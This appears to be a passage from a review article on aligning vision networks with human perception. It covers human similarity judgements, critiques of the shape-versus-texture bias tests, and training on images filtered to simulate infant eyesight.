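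The BREEDS benchmarks test a distribution shift within categories. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet training improved every student on all four benchmarks, and slightly improved the original teacher network too. Muttenthaler and colleagues take the teacher's gain as a hint that the human data matters more here, because a network has little to learn from its own judgements. This is weak evidence, since training on clustered triplets might also have helped the teacher.

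ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that many networks misclassify but people usually don't. AligNet training improved accuracy on it by up to 9.5 percentage points. This gain is notable mainly because accuracy started low, and an ImageNet-trained network still classified only 15% of the photographs correctly after the training. The researchers compared the aligned and unaligned teachers on one-shot learning but not on BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on those two benchmarks is due to the human judgements.

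Strong networks gained less. SigLIP2, which is newer and more accurate than SigLIP, still improved on most one-shot and BREEDS tests, but the effect on variants of ImageNet was negligible or harmful. Human information seems to help less when pretraining has already produced a strong network, much as the car template helped less when there were more photographs.

Pretraining also gives a network abilities that the similarity judgements can't. A network trained from random weights on AligNet triplets alone did almost as well as the pretrained students on two of the BREEDS benchmarks. But when it learned ImageNet categories from one example each, its accuracy was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

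### Different judgements help with different tasks

People can judge similarity by what things are, how they are arranged or how the picture looks. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of image triplets called NIGHTS. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations, which show roughly the same subject but differ in pose, layout, colour and number of objects. People chose the variation more like the reference. The researchers kept only triplets on which all six to ten judges agreed, and trained networks until the chosen variation was closer to the reference than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

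Training on NIGHTS improved the networks at several tasks that depend on layout and detail. It reduced the error in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting, where the researchers estimated the number of objects in an image from the counts of the most similar labelled images. It also improved 16 of 20 scores for dividing an image into its parts and 27 of 36 scores for estimating depth. When matching customers' photographs to shop pictures of the same clothes, a combination of three networks ranked the right item first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%.

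But NIGHTS made the networks worse at classifying natural photographs. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that it harms fine distinctions because images from different categories can look alike, such as photographs of two sparrow species on similar branches. Bringing such pictures together helps a network find similar scenes but makes it worse at identifying the birds.

To test whether any extra triplets would have helped, they also trained on equally large sets from other sources. Triplets from THINGS made counting and clothes matching worse overall. Triplets labelled only by ImageNet category had little effect, and so did human judgements of distortions such as blur and compression. So the kind of judgement matters, and "human alignment" alone does not predict whether a network will improve. But the sets contained different images, so the comparison can't show that the labels had to come from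 people.

Differences in training and tasks may explain why the THINGS result seems to contradict AligNet. Sundaram and colleagues trained directly on THINGS triplets, which also harmed the students in the AligNet experiments. Those students improved when they learned the human choices through a teacher that had kept its own fine distinctions. The tasks also differed. Information that a duck is more like a lizard than a lettuce is useful for recognising animals, but not for counting them.

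Alignment with humans at one level is also a poor predictor of alignment at another. AligNet training hardly changed how well networks predicted human judgements of small distorted patches. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that transformers matched people's perception of image distortions less well when they were larger or trained for longer, although both changes usually raise classification accuracy. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared several measures with how easily people could interpret a network's features. Interpretability correlated strongly with agreement on broad similarity, but not significantly with agreement on where to look in an image.

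### Can very low alignment help too?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue for a U-shaped relationship between how well a network learns and how closely its similarity judgements match people's. In their account, very high and very low alignment are both better than intermediate alignment, so learning does not improve steadily as a network's judgements become more human-like.

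They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat than to a car?" The student interprets each answer in its own feature space. If the two spaces disagree about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons, that fraction of the answers is effectively reversed, as if by a noisy telephone line. Information theory gives the amount of useful information per answer, in bits, as

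$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon) \log_2 (1 - \varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers needed is proportional to $1/C$. With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with none. With 40% it needs about 34 times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. With 90% disagreement the figure is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can simply reverse them back.

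The researchers then compared 491 networks with over 425,000 human similarity judgements. Networks with unusually high or low alignment did learn better from a few examples than those near the average, even after the researchers corrected for ImageNet accuracy. Results on ImageNet-A followed the same pattern. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned networks were right 59.9% of the time, the five least aligned 30.9%, and the five nearest the average 10.3%.

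The experiment supports the theorem less strongly than it appears to. The theorem's worst case is 50% disagreement, the rate for a network with no relation to human judgements, while the experiment's is the average network. These are the same only if the average network agrees with people no more than chance, which is unlikely because even unaligned networks usually do somewhat better. Ordinary training would also be unlikely to produce a network that reversed nearly every human comparison.

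Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that all the networks in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. BEiT may have good features that are organised differently from people's. A family like this could produce the good results on the low-alignment side of the U without any systematic reversal.

The practical conclusion holds despite the objection. A network can learn efficiently without resembling people, and alignment accounted for only about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning on photographs of everyday objects, less on pictures of clothing, and least on handwritten digits. AligNet and the NIGHTS experiments are better evidence on whether making a network more human-like improves it, because they compare the same network before and after training.

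### Similarity changes with context

All these methods give each image a fixed position, but people's judgements of similarity depend on what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When people see these three images beside a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe as the odd one out. A model that ignored the deer picked the dog, presumably because the other two are vehicles.

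Suppose two features record animals and vehicles, so that the dog is $(1, 0)$, the canoe $(0, 1)$ and the cart, which includes a horse, $(1, 1)$. The cart has a dot product of 1 with both the dog and the canoe. If the deer doubles the importance of the animal feature, the dog and the cart become the closest pair. A picture of a lorry could do the same for the vehicle feature and make the dog the odd one out. No single linear transformation can produce both choices.

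Born and colleagues therefore trained a small network to turn the context image $c$ into a matrix $A_c$, and calculated the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij \mid c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j$$

The matrix determines which features, or combinations of features, count in that context. The researchers tested this with both AligNet's students and the original networks. For the aligned SigLIP network, agreement with people's choices was 57.1% at first, 59.5% after a new fixed transformation and 68.5% with the context-sensitive matrix. The other two aligned networks also gained about nine percentage points over the fixed transformation. The paper reports these gains as a relative improvement of up to 15%.

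Part of this gain may come from how Born and colleagues built the test. The original participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like the central one. To make triplets, the researchers combined those two with an image the person had not chosen, and counted the unchosen image as the odd one out. A model that sees the central image can often find the answer by picking the image least like it, whether or not the context changes how similar the three images are to one another. The fixed model never sees the central image, so it can't do this. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than like the rest, which the participants never had to judge. In a cleaner test, people would see the same three images beside different context images and choose the odd one out themselves.

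## Do people rely on shape and machines on texture?

Similarity judgements compare whole images, so they don't show which properties of an image a network's answer depends on. The best-known claim on that subject is that people recognise an object mainly by its shape, while networks trained on ImageNet go mainly by the texture of its surface. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made this claim famous in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which is also the source of the cat in elephant skin. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.)

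### The cue-conflict test

The researchers first tested people and networks on simpler pictures. Both recognised ordinary photographs of objects almost perfectly, but the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider for line drawings of the objects' edges. This did not settle the question, since a network trained only on photographs may fail on a silhouette because it has never seen anything like one, whether it normally relies on shape or texture.

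They therefore made images that look more like photographs but in which shape and texture match different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 categories, such as cat, car, bottle and clock. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly, so each network could recognise the object and the texture separately.

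Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. They had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. In the instructions, the researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's categories into the same 16.

Let $n_s$ be the number of images for which the answer matches the shape, and $n_t$ the number for which it matches the texture. Then

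$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 0.96 |
| AlexNet | 0.43 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16 | 0.17 |

The four networks date from 2012 to 2015. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that such networks use texture because it is enough for the task they learn. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, still had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers for 70% of photographs. An unrestricted network did so for 93%.

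### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is calculated only from images where the model's answer matches either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 0.8, although 90% of its answers match neither cue. A model that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% has the same score.

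The score can also rise while a network's recognition of shape stays the same. If a network names the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%, its shape bias is 0.4. If further training reduces the texture figure to 5% and leaves the shape figure at 20%, the score rises to 0.8, but the network has only become worse at recognising textures.

Discarded answers are common. Geirhos and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet categories, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the other three quarters.

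Restricting the networks to a preselected set of categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, removing "rabbit" from the list changes its answer to "cat", and the network is scored as recognizing a shape it had not ranked first. Calculated from these averages, shape bias is 0.16 with the full list and 0.40 with the short one. Changing only the permitted answers therefore shifts shape bias by nearly as much as the difference between VGG-16 and AlexNet in the table.

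### Textures that contain shapes

Another problem is that the texture images contain shapes, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. For manufactured objects, the original researchers often used pictures crowded with copies of the object, so the "bottle" texture consists of bottles. A network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a small bottle rather than a texture.

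The texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network gathers local evidence from the whole picture, so a texture that fills the frame has an advantage over an outline that appears once.

The icons on the response screen could also have inflated the human score, because they showed the silhouettes of typical objects. Someone who saw both a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and did not know which to report, could look for the icon that matched the outline.

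Kim and colleagues found that people also have trouble identifying the textures. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. On cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people used 16 answers equally often, a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people agreed on about a third of the images. People may therefore favor shape in this test partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

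The REFINED-BIAS benchmark uses separate cues for shape and texture, taken from categories with a distinctive shape or a distinctive texture. The ten shape categories include hourglasses and clocks, and the ten texture categories include strawberries and brain coral. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

The benchmark also replaces the ratio with a separate score for each cue, based on how high the network ranks the correct category among all its possible answers. An image scores 1 if the correct category ranks first, ½ if it ranks second and ¼ if it ranks fourth, and the cue's score is the average over images. A model that rarely recognises either cue therefore no longer ties with one that usually recognises both.

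ImageNet-trained convolutional networks correctly identified an average of 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures in REFINED-BIAS. They did better on texture, but they still recognised many shapes. The shapes and textures were tested with different objects, so some of the gap may only mean that the texture objects, such as strawberries, are easier to recognise than the shape objects, such as hourglasses.

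### Removing one cue at a time

A network's preference between conflicting cues does not show how much it needs either one. Burgert and colleagues measured that need by weakening one cue in ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and recording how much accuracy remained.

The researchers weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. To disrupt global shape, meaning the overall arrangement of the object, they cut the picture into nine squares and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they shuffled 36 smaller squares, each about 37 pixels wide. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph. Participants chose from a list of category names instead of icons, which avoids the problem with the silhouettes.

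The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

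The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on images cut into 36 shuffled squares. A network that recognised animals by their fur should have had little trouble, because the squares still showed the fur. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape, and that the original experiment made this look like a preference for texture.

The two tests did not remove equal amounts of each cue, however. The researchers found that a filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture in a photograph, while the 36-square shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The network therefore kept 80% of its accuracy after losing about half of the texture, and 28% after losing most of the shape. Removing all the texture might have reduced its accuracy much more. Shuffling small squares also disrupts the global arrangement and adds false edges where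 the squares meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove any cue completely and that such artefacts might affect the networks.

Comparisons within one column are fairer because every observer faced the same change. When images were cut into small shuffled pieces, the standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy, a much smaller share than people kept. A newer training recipe raised this to 62% without changing the architecture. Some of that gain may come from practice, since modern recipes often distort the training images in ways that resemble the test. EfficientNet, another convolutional network with a modern recipe, kept only 24%.

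People hardly needed the global arrangement either, since a part such as an elephant's trunk identifies the animal wherever it is in the picture. They kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the picture was cut into nine squares and shuffled, even though people in the cue-conflict experiment nearly always chose the shape.

The features a network relies on also depend on what it has to recognise. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on satellite and aerial images, and it lost far more accuracy without texture than networks trained on everyday objects. This makes sense because fields and housing estates differ more in pattern than in outline. On medical images, colour mattered most.

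### Same pieces, different object

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks can use the arrangement of parts at all by keeping the parts the same and changing only their positions. Each picture consists of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, and can be rearranged to form a different one, such as an elephant. An image generator makes both at once. At each step, it works out one change that would make the picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then combines the two changes.

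A network scores only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. A network that counted the pieces but ignored their positions would have to give both pictures the same answer, so it would never get a pair right. Losing sensitivity to texture can raise a network's shape bias, but it can't raise this score.

The 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested varied widely in their scores on the pairs. A vision transformer trained on labels was right on 76% of ImageNet photographs but only 24% of the pairs. A SigLIP model of the same size, trained on images and captions, was right on 75% of ImageNet and 78% of the pairs. The best models did nearly as well as people. Across all the models, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in scores on the pairs, and training on stylised images, which greatly increases shape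 bias, barely changed those scores.

The researchers also examined how DINOv2, one of the better models, solved the task. A transformer divides an image into patches and lets them exchange information in each layer. The model's score collapsed when the researchers let patches in the middle layers exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked those nearby exchanges and kept the distant ones. The model therefore seems to combine widely separated parts of the picture, as recognition by global shape would require.

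The anagrams are all painting-like pictures on a grey background, which may put networks trained only on ImageNet photographs at a disadvantage. SigLIP's training data probably included many more paintings. But unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since both pictures in a pair have the same style and a model still has to tell the two arrangements apart.

### Shading and solid form

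Shading, like outlines and parts, is evidence of shape because it indicates how a surface curves. Replacing an object's texture usually removes the shading or leaves some of the old texture behind. To avoid this, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, used 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, including elephants, mugs and telephones. They rendered each model from twelve angles and covered it with textures from the ten categories. Each image had two versions, one with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on one another, and one with only a flat silhouette filled with the texture.

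Without shading, five networks named the shape in 35% of images on average and the texture in 27%. With shading, the figures were 46% and 19%. Swin, a transformer that compares patches within small windows, was the only network that named the texture more often than the shape, and it did so only without shading.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.22 in the original cue-conflict test, but its score here was 0.56 without shading and 0.69 with it. The two tests used different categories, so no single cause explains the change. But the new images had plain black backgrounds, which removed the advantage that a texture gets from filling the whole picture. Much of the texture bias measured in the cue-conflict test may therefore have come from the images rather than the network.

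People still did far better. 125 students identified 87% of the flat shapes and 92% of the shaded ones. When asked for the texture of the flat objects, they were right 56% of the time. They answered by pressing keys instead of clicking on silhouettes, so icons that suggest shape can't be the whole reason people are good at it.

Only the students knew which cue to report. Cutler and colleagues reply that this can't explain the gap, because shape and texture answers together made up only 61% of the networks' answers for flat images. Even if every texture answer had been a shape answer, the networks would still have been well below 87%.

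The effect of shading also depended on viewpoint. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% for unusual angles, but they scored 95% for typical angles with or without it. The networks gained 8 points for unusual angles and 12 for typical ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. This is possible, but people had little room to improve on typical views, while the networks had plenty.

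Recognition across viewpoints can be tested without category names. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) uses 68,200 greyscale images of 200 objects and checks which images are nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. A network that recognises shape across viewpoints should place different views of one object close together.

### When only the outline is left

Researchers can also test the use of global shape by removing everything except the outline from an image. In a 2026 *iScience* paper, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training, according to the Swiss newspaper report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026).

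The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into solid black silhouettes. Others showed a texture such as fur with no recognisable outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but destroyed the large outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and people outperformed every network when only the silhouette was available.

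The newspaper attributes the result to the networks' reliance on local details and textures. Silhouettes alone can't establish that, because a black shape on a plain background is unlike most training photographs, while people have seen road signs, shadows and cartoons all their lives. Geirhos and colleagues turned to style transfer for this reason. The result does show that the networks' knowledge of shape doesn't carry over to silhouettes as well as people's does.

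Training on more images may narrow such gaps. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented pictures of objects such as bananas and shovels. To recognise each object, an observer has to join separate pieces of line into an outline. Networks begin to approach human performance on this kind of task only with around five billion training images, thousands of times more than ImageNet contains.

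### Why a network can lose global shape and not miss it

The results of the suppression test and the silhouette test seem to conflict. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the global arrangement was disrupted, and the better networks kept about 95%, close to the human figure. But every network did worse than people when only global shape remained.

Disrupting a cue tests whether an observer needs it when other cues are available, while isolating a cue tests whether it is enough for recognition. Suppose a network gives an object 3 points for familiar parts, 1 for its overall outline and 1 for its surface, and names the object if the total is at least 3. An ordinary photograph scores 5. Disrupting the outline leaves 4 points, so the network still names the object, but a silhouette has only the outline's 1 point, so the network fails. A network that gave the outline 3 points instead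 of 1 would pass both tests, so disrupting the outline doesn't distinguish the two networks.

The network in this example might also contain good information about outlines but give it too little weight. Cutler and colleagues found some evidence of this in a vision transformer that recognised 62% of the shaded shapes. They left its features unchanged and retrained only its final layer, using images in which texture did not indicate the category. Its accuracy rose to 98%. The test images showed the same 100 objects as the training images, so some of this improvement may come from learning those particular objects.

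People can recognise an object from its overall shape alone better than almost any network tested, and older ImageNet-trained networks depend more than people do on intact small details. But these experiments contradict the broader claim that ImageNet-trained networks recognise objects by texture and largely ignore shape. Standard networks do badly when small parts are broken up, even though much of the texture remains, and they can classify objects by shape rather than texture when the texture does not cover the background.

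Networks trained on images and text come closest to people. CLIP, an early and widely used example, was within about three percentage points of the human figure in every column of the suppression table, and SigLIP solved 78% of the anagram pairs. Text may not be the cause, because DINOv2 solved 61% of the pairs after learning from images without captions. All these models also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. The scores are for image encoders, which turn a picture into features, not for the chat assistants built on them. An assistant can inspect a picture at length and reason about what it might show, so its answers could be better or worse than its encoder's score suggests.

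## Can a human-like bias be produced by changing what a network sees?

In the example of the cat in elephant skin, a few conflicting pictures in the training set were enough to make a classifier identify images by outline. Researchers have tried the same approach on real networks.

### Paintings and blur

To correct the texture bias found in their cue-conflict experiment, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that a cat's surface texture no longer helped to identify it. Networks trained on these stylised images had a much higher shape bias.

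Training on stylised images did less for the networks' use of overall shape, as the visual anagrams showed. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50 trained this way. The test pictures showed scenes whose layout forms a hidden object. The network named the object in 14% of them, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its features still grouped the pictures mainly by scene. It had apparently learned to ignore texture without learning to combine the parts of an outline into a whole shape. This training also does not draw on human data, since people do not grow up seeing stylised images.

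Human vision starts out blurry. A newborn's eyesight is worse than 20/600, so a newborn must be closer than 20 feet to see a detail that an adult can see from 600 feet. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that this early blur is useful because it forces the visual system to combine information over larger areas. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vogelsang's group trained networks on blurred faces before sharp ones. The networks recognised faces better, and their units came to respond to larger areas of the picture.

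Some evidence from children fits the proposal. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of children born with cataracts, whose sight starts out fairly sharp after surgery. These children can tell faces apart by individual features but miss changes in how the features are arranged. However, they also saw very little in their first weeks or months, which could have caused the deficit by itself.

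Adults also see blur, at the edge of vision and wherever the eye is out of focus. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024) therefore trained networks on a mix of clear and blurry images, and these networks predicted neural responses better than standard networks did. Blur training also makes networks more robust, but Lu and colleagues note that it had left them far short of the human shape bias. Some of the benefit may not require retraining, since *Low-Pass Filtering Improves* (2026) reports that blurring only the test images also makes networks behave more like people.

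### Turning infant eyesight into image filters

Lu and colleagues suspected that earlier work had copied too little of human development. They collected measurements of three abilities from birth to age 25: acuity (how fine a detail people can see), contrast sensitivity (how faint a pattern they can see) and colour vision. They fitted a smooth curve to the measurements of each ability and used the curves to filter the training images. The filters first simulate a newborn's vision, and the simulated age increases by a fixed number of months with each pass through the data. They call this a developmental visual diet.

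The acuity filter is a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. Its width in pixels is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100 \cdot x}$$

where $w$ is the width of the image and $x$ is acuity as a fraction. For an image 224 pixels wide, the blur is about 9 pixels at 20/600, 1.5 pixels at 20/100 and 0.3 pixels at the normal adult 20/20, where it is hardly visible.

The colour filter mixes the photograph with a grey copy:

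$$I = (1 - S)\, I_{\text{grey}} + S\, I_{\text{colour}}$$

$S$ is colour sensitivity, which rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

The contrast filter is more complicated. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, each with its own power. The filter deletes every wave whose power is below

$$T = \frac{P_{\max}\, \beta\, (1 - C)}{\max(t/\lambda,\; 1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $t$ is the simulated age in months, and $C$ is contrast sensitivity at that age as a share of its adult peak. The researchers choose $\beta$ and $\lambda$. In one version of the diet, $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $\lambda$ is 150. At birth, when $C$ is 0, the filter then deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. If $C$ were 0.5 at 60 months, the cut-off would be half as high. Once $C$ reaches 1, the filter deletes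 nothing.

The third setting is the number of months per pass. At one month per pass, the network takes 300 passes to reach the age of 25, the longest the researchers trained any network. At four months per pass, it takes 75.

### Results of the developmental diet

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary images, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. A version of the diet tuned for accuracy raised both figures, to 0.70 and 65.03%. A version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range. Lu and colleagues report that a compromise between the two versions, with a shape bias of 0.83, lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The shape-tuned version presumably lowered it more, because it increases the network's simulated age most slowly and so includes little training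 on clear images.

The researchers tried 48 combinations of the three settings on a smaller dataset and picked versions partly by their shape bias, so the figure of 0.90 is not a prediction from infant eyesight. The same human curves gave 0.70 or 0.90 depending on how the researchers converted them into filters. But with the settings unchanged, the diet also raised shape bias on ecoset and ImageNet, in eight other architectures and in networks that learned without labels, so the general effect does not depend on fresh tuning.

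Lu and colleagues also point out that a strong shape bias appeared by a simulated age of 20 months, much as children show one by about age two. This match is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose how many months each training pass represents, and because the children's test, which looks at how they extend a new name to other objects, differs from the network's.

Shape bias can rise merely because a network gets worse at texture, so the test with hidden objects is useful additional evidence. It uses 6,874 pictures from the IllusionBench benchmark, in which, for instance, the parts of a city or a forest are arranged to form a cat or a teapot.

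| | Named the hidden object (%) | Named the scene (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7 | about 60 |
| ResNet-50, diet tuned for accuracy | 16.4 | 46.3 |
| ResNet-50, diet tuned for shape | 36.2 | 20.1 |

The network tuned for shape named the hidden object four times as often as the ordinary network did, so it did more than stop naming scenes. It still missed the object in nearly two thirds of the pictures. The version that lost no accuracy did about as well as CLIP, which scored 15% to 17%.

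The shape-tuned network also beat some chat assistants of the time, including GPT-4o at 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21%. Lu and colleagues say they asked the assistants to look for the hidden shape, but the prompt they published only asks for one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. An assistant that named the scene was following that prompt, so the low scores don't show that it couldn't recognize the hidden shape.

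The researchers tested the compromise version on 16 kinds of degraded image. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with defects such as heavy compression or missing pixels. The gain on blurred images is unsurprising because the network was trained on so many of them. The gain on noisy images is more informative because the training images contained no noise, although a network that has learned not to rely on faint patterns may also be less affected by random ones.

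Adversarial attacks also did less damage to networks trained with the diet. Under the strongest one-step attack, their accuracy was 40%, compared with 17% for networks trained without it. Under a repeated attack, the figures were 39% and 11%. But these attacks were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Networks trained directly on adversarial images resisted such attacks better, though they did worse on most natural degradations and took 4.6 times as long to train.

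### Does the order of the images matter?

A network on the diet sees many degraded images, and this alone might explain its shape bias. Lu and colleagues tested whether the developmental order adds anything by training another network with the same filter settings shuffled in time, so that it might see a newborn's view straight after a teenager's.

Shuffling weakened the effect. After the simulated age of 20 months, the network trained in developmental order had a higher shape bias than the shuffled one, averaged over three runs, with more shape answers and fewer texture answers. The ordered network also finished training on clear images, while the shuffled one finished on a mixture. This could have helped the ordered network name shapes in the clear test images, but it would not obviously make it name fewer textures.

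The order may matter less for robustness. Raj and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a schedule that started with strong blur and repeatedly halved it. For most of the last 80% of training, the images were sharp except for some blurred ones mixed in so that the network could still recognize them. The table gives the percentage of images the network misclassified.

| Training images | Errors on clean images | Errors on corrupted images |
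|---|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| Blurred first, then sharp | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| One fifth blurred throughout | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Sharp first, then blurred | 15.0 | 36.0 |

Reversing the schedule did a lot of harm, but this is a poor test of order because it also greatly increased the amount of blur. The reversed network spent 160 of its 200 passes on the blurriest stage, compared with 13 for the original. Mixing in blurred images throughout training is a fairer comparison, and it worked almost as well as the schedule. The 0.4-point difference is too small to mean much, because the same schedule averaged 18.8% in another of the paper's experiments. RandAugment, a standard method that randomly alters training images and has nothing to do with infants, also reduced the figure to 18.8%, with fewer errors on clean images than the schedule.

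No other group appears to have repeated the full developmental diet, but Cai and colleagues came close. They trained networks, without labels, on video from a camera worn by a young child. During the first 30% of training, the frames went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour, but had no contrast filter. The networks also learned to give neighbouring frames similar features, which approximates the continuity of real visual experience. Using two learning methods, SimCLR and DINO, they compared this schedule with a shuffled version and with standard training. The table gives shape bias.

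| | Developmental order | Shuffled order | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| SimCLR, transformer | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| DINO, ResNet | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| DINO, transformer | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Developmental order beat shuffled order in all four cases, which supports Lu and colleagues' result. But every network still favoured texture, and one gained nothing over standard training. The SimCLR ResNet recognised 41% of silhouettes, compared with 54% after standard training, where guessing would give 33%. Cai and colleagues used only three categories and calculated shape bias slightly differently, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 0.90 from the developmental diet.

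An experiment with deliberately misleading data suggests why the order of training images could matter. Cheon and Paik (2025), in *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, used digits whose colour nearly always predicted the answer and photographs whose type of corruption nearly always did so. Some networks started with grey, blurred images and gradually received sharper, more colourful ones. They did about as well as normally trained networks on test images that followed the misleading pattern, and much better on images that broke it.

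A network can't learn to rely on colour while its images are grey. More surprisingly, it doesn't switch to colour later. One possible reason is that training changes a network in proportion to its errors. If the network can already recognise most of the digits by shape when colour appears, it makes few errors, so training does little to make it learn an easier rule. When the stages are shuffled, colour is available from the start.

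Strong degradation can also help without any schedule. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on images degraded by blur, noise or weather (snow, fog and rain). They compared the networks with people who watched heavily degraded pictures gradually become clearer until they could recognise the object. The networks were not trained on the human results. Every kind of degraded training brought the networks' recognition thresholds closer to people's. Blur gave the broadest gains in robustness, and noise gave the closest match to people. Weather helped less, apparently because it was milder. In support of this explanation, weak noise was also much less effective than strong noise.

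### Why contrast did more than blur

Lu and colleagues retrained the compromise version with every combination of the three filters to find out which part of the diet produced the shape bias.

| Filters used | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast alone had by far the largest effect, although earlier studies had focused on blur. It also contributed the most to robustness against most kinds of degradation. The researchers trained only one network for each combination, so small differences, such as 0.41 versus 0.44, may be due to chance, but a gap of 0.3 is unlikely to be.

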